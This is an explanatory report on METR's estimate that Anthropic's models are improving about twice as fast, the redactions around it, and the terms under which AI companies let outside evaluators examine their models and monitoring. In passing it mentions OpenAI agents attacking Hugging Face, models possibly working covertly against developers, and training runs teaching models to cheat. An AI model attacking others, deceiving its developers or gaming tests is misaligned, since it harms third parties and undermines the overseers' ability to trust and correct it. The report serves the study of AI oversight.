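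METR's study of Anthropic's pace took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it. That is about half a year of one person's work, or about nine times the three weeks David Rein spent testing Anthropic's monitoring in the spring. The METR team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer access.

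The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic.

Few models have taken all the tests, so a simple average of their scores wouldn't work. An old model might have a high average because it took only easy tests. The index instead uses item response theory, the same family of methods as METR's time horizon. In its standard form, the theory predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

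score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer fits C, D and a to all the known scores at once. This puts every model on one scale, provided enough models have taken tests from more than one group. Few scores link Anthropic's internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

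To measure a change of pace, an analyst plots capability against time and fits one straight line to the data before a chosen date and another to the data after it. The speed-up is the second line's slope divided by the first's. Commenting on METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Combined with METR's main speed-up estimate of 1.9, that implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. At that earlier rate, the past year's gain would have taken almost two years.

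Mowshowitz notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its latest Haiku model. To place these models on the same timeline as the public ones, METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees could use them. The later internal models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that progress then continued at its old rate, as one could from the public models alone.

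But a jump and a faster trend could both have happened. When dprkay refitted the chart to allow for a jump at Mythos, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new trend ten weeks after Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, raised the ratio to 1.69. Both figures are rough because dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 draw the new charts from METR's published one, but they show that the acceleration doesn't depend entirely on how one treats Mythos.

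### Why the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for its main estimate. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's choice of models and its assumptions about the scale matter at least as much, but the interval doesn't account for them.

The scale is a problem because a point on the index has no natural size. Suppose a model family gains 15 points in one year and 29 in the next. If every point is worth the same, the rate of progress has nearly doubled. But if the second year's points are worth only 60% as much, because the harder benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than the index implies, the gain is worth about 17 of the old points and progress has sped up only slightly.

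METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so better statistics can't show which estimate is right without some outside reason to prefer one difficulty scale.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their real ability, in which case some of the later rise is not real progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the combined trend a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The second explanation is more flattering to Anthropic, and the public evidence doesn't favour either.

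| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | "Not yet" 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's refits, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 and 1.69 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 |

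The last row is an informed opinion. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and easily graded results. METR said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It based the estimate partly on AECI and partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

News coverage left out most of this. An Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This is a fair summary of METR's central estimate, but the restriction to well-specified tasks matters a great deal. METR says the link between its benchmark results and broader abilities is uncertain.

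The public numbers alone would support a more cautious statement, such as that Anthropic's research is probably faster, perhaps 1.5 times as fast or perhaps twice as fast. Every estimate in the table is above 1, so Anthropic very likely has sped up, but none of them can show whether the speedup is more than twofold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It confidently ruled out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute. It also thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

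The 80% is ambiguous. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would make the company 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply rather than add, AI alone would make it 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, arrived at 1.7 and shortened their forecasts mainly because of METR's study. The differences between these figures are trivial compared with the uncertainty in the 80% itself, which METR calls substantial.

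Anthropic's employees also disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, METR quotes 11 researchers and two of them mention hiring. A third, whom METR calls researcher L, prefers an explanation that appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

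METR also looked at polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, in which employees voted with emoji. On average, respondents said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

#### Why a doubling needs much faster researchers

A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. Cotra, who did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence, argues that doubling the overall pace would require roughly a tenfold gain for researchers.

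Models improve because companies find better methods and use more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three, so researchers must find them three times as fast. If methods had contributed two thirds of the old progress, researchers would have to find them 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

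Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that work and computing power for experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the amount of work, so doubling the rate takes four times the work and tripling it takes nine times.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace, and guesses that it now multiplies researchers' work by about ten. In her estimate, each researcher does ten days of work in a day, including the thinking and reading. That is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

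Cotra notes that this matches the Slack polls well. The match isn't very impressive, because her assumptions could easily have given five or twenty, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

Her calculation also gives anyone who finds a tenfold gain unbelievable a reason to doubt that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace. In April, Anthropic reported a staff survey that put the productivity gain from AI at fourfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered a true fourfold gain very unlikely, if it meant that employees did everything four times as fast. If Redwood was right, the gain would have had to grow from less than fourfold to about tenfold in roughly half a year. Better internal models could explain part of that rise, but probably not all of it.

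#### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's figures on code suggest a gain in between. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the figure, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. For instance, if coding and all other work matter equally and only the amount of code increases eightfold, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

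Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the assumption about the value of code is the obvious weakness in Kwa's estimate. If much of Anthropic's extra code is longer than necessary, or does things nobody would have bothered with before, the real gain could be well below Kwa's figure.

None of these calculations establishes METR's 80%. Code and polls show how much AI changes employees' work, and the index shows how fast the models improve, but connecting the two requires assumptions about how research works. METR believed it had better evidence for that connection, but Anthropic redacted it.

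### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR lists what it saw but couldn't describe, though some redactions are hard to explain without revealing the redacted content.

| Redacted evidence | What readers can't check |
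|---|---|
| Key intermediate measures | Whether other evidence also points to a doubling |
| Estimates of progress in algorithms | How much better methods contributed |
| Details of bottlenecks | Whether anything is likely to slow the acceleration |
| Details of forecasts | What Anthropic expects from its next models |

Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure almost entirely on trust. They can refit the index, as dprkay did, but the index shows that progress sped up, not why. They can't check METR's confident statement about training compute, even though that statement does more than any other to rule out an ordinary explanation.

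The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's significantly uncertain. Mowshowitz assumes that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. That may well be true, but METR's own team was not unanimous, so people who read all the evidence could evidently still disagree about what it meant.

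Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, responded on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. He also said the details could show other labs how to go faster. This concern is serious because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was studying. But it doesn't explain why a government, or a second group of evaluators under the same confidentiality rules, couldn't see the evidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the evidence.

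Anthropic also withdrew midway from one part of the study, a check on how the company divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. The withdrawal doesn't affect the estimate of speed, but readers can't learn from the study whether safety work is keeping up.

METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this work, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives readers a reason to wonder whether it softened its complaints.

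### Self-improving AI or a late catch-up

Mowshowitz, who thinks recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027, emphasises that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also considers this finding significant, despite the study's limits. But Anthropic's redactions include the details of the bottlenecks, and the lack of a clear one is weak evidence about research that nobody has yet tried to do at that speed.

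Cotra calls the study the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, much more important than the attack on Hugging Face. She writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) also cites METR's result as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development.

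The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Researchers described "signs of life", which could mean that such contributions are close. So far, METR mostly describes people doing research faster with AI's help, and the research still depends on them.

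The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost as OpenAI a year later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Their rate of improvement doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible even in Epoch's public index.

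OpenAI's case counts against Cotra's argument in particular. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have sped up OpenAI's research much, yet its models kept improving at the faster rate. A company can evidently double its pace and sustain it for some time without making its researchers ten times as productive.

METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation, since METR thinks causes other than AI mattered a good deal then. METR disagrees with nostalgebraist about what has kept the pace up since. Its evidence on compute doesn't obviously refute nostalgebraist, because a company could move existing computing power into reinforcement learning without increasing its total compute any faster. METR had data on compute for each kind of training and may have considered this possibility, but readers of the public version can't tell.

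A one-off boost should leave Anthropic's progress on a steeper but straight line, as one seems to have done at OpenAI. If AI is increasingly improving AI, the line should keep bending upwards. dprkay suspects that it already has, with a speed-up of about 1.5 times for much of 2026 that reached two times only recently. But there are so few models, and their scores are so uncertain, that a gradual bend is hard to tell from a single break. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration, it compared a line with one break against several smooth curves, and also fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models.

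A straight line on the index could also be partly an artefact. Researchers write new benchmarks in response to models' abilities, and companies train models with benchmarks in mind, so dprkay wonders whether the scale tends to produce straight lines regardless of the real pace of progress. Anthropic's benchmarks are also saturating, so fewer tests can distinguish its newest models.

Naam's comparison of forecasts with agents' work at OpenAI and Google raises a different doubt. It suggests that benchmark gains carry over only partly to real research. If so, Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on gradable tasks without becoming twice as useful to the people building the next models. The feedback loop would then be weaker than the index suggests, even if METR's estimate of 1.9 is right.

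## The terms on which AI companies let METR in

Anthropic could remove most of METR's best evidence from the November study because METR had agreed in advance to allow it. METR has no legal power to enter an AI company or demand documents, so what it learns inside one depends on the terms the company accepts. Those terms have improved a lot since 2023, when Barnes's team got little more than a model and a confidentiality agreement, but they still leave the companies with most of the control.

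### Tests before release

OpenAI dates its support for independent testing to the launch of GPT-4, when it first let outsiders test early checkpoints (saved copies of an unfinished model). Barnes's team, which was still part of ARC, tested early versions of both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It didn't get the final version of GPT-4, and it couldn't fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that ordinary instructions don't. The team said it would need both the final version and the ability to fine-tune it to reliably judge what the released model could do.

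METR later described this work as informal pilots. It had to correct some people's assumptions that it officially oversaw the big AI companies and that it would tell the public about anything alarming.

Outside tests also sometimes came too late to affect the decision to launch. METR tested GPT-4o in 2024, after OpenAI had launched the text version. The results went into the system card, a company's description of a model's abilities and safety tests.

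By 2025 the companies were sharing more with METR. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, that METR and other assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 and the final release candidates. This addressed one of the two complaints from 2023.

Time was still short. METR needs at least a week or two to measure a time horizon. It gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, so if it had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had only six days before the model's release to decide how to respond.

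OpenAI also reviewed METR's public account of GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on the interim report. He said the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document that wasn't meant as formal oversight. The removals do look fairly harmless, but some of METR's agreements at the time required it to submit evaluation reports for the company's approval, so a company could withhold approval instead of redacting anything.

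### Access to the company's own evidence

METR argued in January 2025 that testing a finished model does nothing about the months when the company's staff were already using it. Much of METR's later work has concerned what happens inside companies.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, received more nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation, and commented on what Anthropic had left out of the public version. For METR's May 2026 review, Anthropic provided five passages it had removed from the public report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This was far more than access to a model for testing, but METR still relied mostly on what Anthropic told it.

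METR (2025) announced a plan to assess the whole industry regularly, in partnership with the companies. The first result was the rogue-deployment assessment of May 2026, for which four companies supplied nonpublic information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms as a meaningful improvement on the old approval deals but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

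Until a company had approved the use of its nonpublic information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and then left, and a company with something embarrassing to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave. Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any nonpublic information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment.

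The length of METR's access varied widely. It spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring, six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and eleven weeks on the pace of Anthropic's research. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, according to METR's *Updates*.

### The rules of 14 October 2026

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026 and applied it three weeks later in its review of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, but METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says it described every redaction important to its conclusions.

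If METR finds that a company's monitoring is weak and the company redacts the test results, the new rules let METR publish its conclusion and state that the main evidence is missing. Under an approval deal, the company could have held up the whole report. The disclosure helps readers see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the missing evidence themselves.

Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks this isn't good enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk about outsiders "verifying" safety claims and "auditing" compliance, as companies and commentators do. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and the companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could check. A financial auditor can sign off a set of accounts in a paragraph because accountants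 broadly agree on what the accounts should contain. METR has no such standard, so other researchers need to see its evidence and debate it.

She's right, and her argument applies to METR's own redacted reports as much as to anyone else's.

The companies have a legitimate reason to keep some control, since METR could leak their secrets by accident. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

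### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", naming METR as an example. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to get this access.

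The team's six members have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

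The right to comment on redactions may be the most valuable part of the deal, because a company that redacts too much risks having METR say so. METR had already commented on Anthropic's redactions in its October 2025 review, and Anthropic has now said publicly that METR is free to make such comments. But METR has to be willing to use this right despite the risk to its future access.

It's also unclear how narrow the categories are. METR said in a review published three weeks after the announcement that Anthropic could redact *any* nonpublic information. The assessment behind that review began in August, before the new arrangement, which might explain the difference. A report produced entirely under the October terms would show how narrow the categories are.

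Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes METR's position sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers and the bank can't remove them.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but her point about repeatable tests is a good one. If METR's conclusions rest on what six people happened to notice, a second team could reach different ones.

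### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on 12 September, soon after Amodei did. Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce is reviewing the company's internal alignment tests, and Goodfire is examining what goes on inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

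METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample the run's checkpoints and its training, test and monitoring records, and it decides what to search for. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes OpenAI as having preliminarily agreed to another METR test of its monitoring.

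METR can now examine the records of a training run directly, whereas in the Hugging Face investigation it had no mandate to study how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Teams from METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | About what Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff can see | Material agreed for each assessment |
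| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information, and OpenAI can ask for delays |

Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors. But he says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise, and the table supports that criticism.

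Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. In her view, employees are the ones who tell outsiders what they have missed.

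Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Anyone who wanted to raise a problem quietly would therefore have a good reason not to approach the team.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if a researcher mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but the logs don't show it and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is partly justified, because people get things wrong in casual conversation, but it gives OpenAI a lot of influence over what Apollo can report as fact.

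OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Those are fair points about a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised something else two months earlier.

Narrow access isn't always worse. To find out whether a training run taught a model to cheat, METR probably needs the run's records much more than the company's Slack messages. But an outsider with narrow access has to know in advance what to ask for.

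The terms of access may already be a problem for Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits as essential to the agreement, and Apollo has started to use that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding.

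OpenAI's right to ask for delays is reasonable when a report describes a security hole, since publishing it early would help attackers. It makes much less sense for a finding that a model is deceptive. If OpenAI released the model during the delay, people would start using it before the public learned about the problem.

### How independent METR is

METR doesn't take money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for the work of the six METR staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). In this respect, METR is more independent than an ordinary financial auditor, who is paid by the company being audited.

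METR got its first large grant through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Nine months earlier, it had told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

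The companies do give METR free tokens. METR used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, which is less than 1% of those commitments, so it could have paid for them itself. METR depends on the companies for access rather than money, because only the company that owns an unreleased model or internal records can let METR examine them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

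The first charge relies on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same standard.

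People also move between AI companies and the groups that evaluate them. Barnes came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and one member of the team that assessed Anthropic's research was offered a job by Anthropic during the assessment. This is hard to avoid in a small field, because most people who understand how frontier models are trained learned it at a frontier company. OpenAI's agreements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually stop someone from moving directly between the two.

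METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports, as it did with the job offer. Disclosure is better than silence, but readers still cannot tell how much a friendship influenced a judgment.

Other critics suspect evaluators like METR of the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI catastrophe. Two of METR's funders, Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, have roots in that movement. So METR might go easy on Anthropic because its staff have friends there, or exaggerate the danger because its donors expect danger. Its record doesn't fit either suspicion very well. METR published the study in which AI slowed programmers down, and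 it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but told the company that its evidence for this was inadequate.

Gyges's second charge, about staffing, has some merit. If the six people at Anthropic are all technical staff, they are more than a fifth of METR's technical team, and METR couldn't place similar teams in many other companies. The $71 million should help, though even with that money METR can't quickly add people with the right experience.

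The third criticism, that access is voluntary, is the most serious, and METR can't fix it. Anthropic withdrew from one part of METR's study midway, and nothing obliged it to continue. Critics cited by IT之家 want stronger government regulation for a different reason. They say the arrangement could create conflicts of interest, and they cite problems in the auditing industry as evidence.

Still, Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. A company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to choose an evaluator that had already published a criticism of its risk report, and then give up its veto. METR could fairly be called a well-informed observer that Anthropic can dismiss. Such an observer is useful as long as nobody treats its presence as a substitute for regulation.

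### What companies have changed

AI companies often cite METR's results in their documents, but a citation doesn't show that the results affected a decision. OpenAI describes outside tests as a supplement to the ones it runs under its own safety framework. It could include METR's time horizon for GPT-5 in the system card and still make the release decision as it would have without METR.

The oldest and best-documented change is that AI companies now publish frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to an idea that METR introduced in 2023. The first company piloted one that September, and twelve now publish one. METR wasn't the only cause, because many of the companies promised at a 2024 government summit in Seoul to write such policies. Publishing a policy doesn't guarantee that a company will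 follow it. But Anthropic now has to say publicly whether it has crossed a threshold, and it might not have had any thresholds without METR's work.

METR has also influenced how companies test and describe their models. It made recommendations about OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and published them with OpenAI's follow-up. Anthropic revised its 2025 sabotage report several times during METR's review. In May 2026, METR said it expected Anthropic to update its February risk report too, after the complaint about the employee survey. These corrections matter to anyone who relies on the reports, but a company can make them without changing the model.

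Safeguards are a more practical matter. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses it found in the company's monitoring.

It's harder to say how much credit METR deserves for its improved access. Amodei named METR in his commitment, which suggests that its earlier work had earned some trust. But he and Altman made their promises after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, when both companies badly needed to reassure people. It's also unclear how much METR influenced Anthropic's November admission that it was close to its threshold for AI-accelerated research, because the company had already privately estimated that it was.

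None of these examples involves a company delaying or cancelling a release because of what METR found, and METR's own list of its work doesn't include one that does. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and both came out. The tests may still have been useful, since a model that passes should go ahead. A company may also have changed its plans privately after hearing from METR, and confidentiality agreements could prevent METR from saying so.

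## Use of METR's findings by governments, forecasters and investors

Several forecasters have published new predictions because of METR's work, and they say so. Governments cite METR's figures, and Britain's AI Security Institute has adopted its method, but there is little evidence that METR's findings have led a government to make a decision. The evidence that investors have acted on the findings is weaker still, though journalists often write as if METR's chart moved markets.

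### The International AI Safety Report

Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February 2026, to give governments a shared summary of the science. Its main forecast about software draws on Kwa and colleagues' time-horizon paper. The experts predict that if the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, AI will have an 80% success rate on projects of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and of several days by 2030. They also cite METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%.

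They interpret the chart well, warning that even 80% success is probably too low for many professional uses and that METR's tasks lack the incomplete information and coordination of real work. They make one mistake, in an early section, where they write that the "complexity" of the tasks doubles, as Booth did in TIME, although METR measures length.

Some of their numbers were already out of date, though. They write that the most capable systems succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours, which was METR's estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025. By mid-January 2026 the record was about five hours, according to Cotra.

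The seven-month doubling time was also starting to look too slow. METR published its faster estimate, 131 days for models since 2023, only days before the experts' report, too late for such a long document to include it. But the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's original paper had already suggested progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. METR had only six data points for this, so the experts had a decent reason to prefer the longer-term trend.

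The choice of doubling time matters a great deal to a government planning for 2030. Suppose the 80% horizon was 30 minutes in February 2026. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 52 hours (six and a half working days) by the start of 2030, while doubling every 4.2 months would bring it to nearly 1,200 hours (seven months of work). The experts cover faster progress elsewhere, in scenarios developed with the OECD, one of which has AI doing many month-long professional tasks by 2030. But the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* repeated the slower projection, crediting it to "a study" without naming METR.

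The experts' use of METR's trend doesn't show that any government acted on it. Australia's Department of Industry notes on its page *International AI safety report 2026* that the report is meant to inform policy and makes no specific recommendations.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cites METR and also measures time horizons itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to hacking. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on AISI's own tests, found performance in some areas doubling every eight months.

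AISI gave models self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting a security weakness. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. AISI limited every attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate this length for them.

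In November 2025, AISI, a British government body, estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI's internal work therefore had a much shorter doubling time for hacking at a time when the experts' report was giving governments a seven-month figure for software.

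AISI compared its result with METR's by calculating a doubling time from METR's data for roughly the same period, at the same 80% reliability. It got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. METR hadn't published that figure itself, but the comparison is fair and was up to date.

The agreement is useful evidence because AISI used different tasks and human completion times. But it isn't fully independent, because both groups use the same method and have the same problem with strong models. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt.

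AISI says it tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. This is the closest connection between METR's ideas and government action, but AISI could have justified a warning without a time horizon, because Mythos Preview also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts.

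AISI has adopted METR's method, and METR runs its tests on AISI's Inspect software. METR has since released Hawk, its own software for running evaluations on a large scale. METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 describes Hawk as for use by others, "including at least one government unit", but doesn't name the unit.

### The United States

METR gave the US government its main result before publishing it. METR's *AI action plan comment*, a 2025 submission on the government's plans for AI, described "forthcoming research" showing that the time horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, to over 30 minutes. It said that AI systems would be able to do month-long tasks within another five years if the trend continued, and warned that AI's improvement at AI research could become "very destabilizing".

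The extrapolation was consistent with METR's own trend. Going from half an hour to a working month takes about 8.4 doublings, or just under five years at seven months each. Still, a submission shows only what METR wanted officials to know, not whether they used it.

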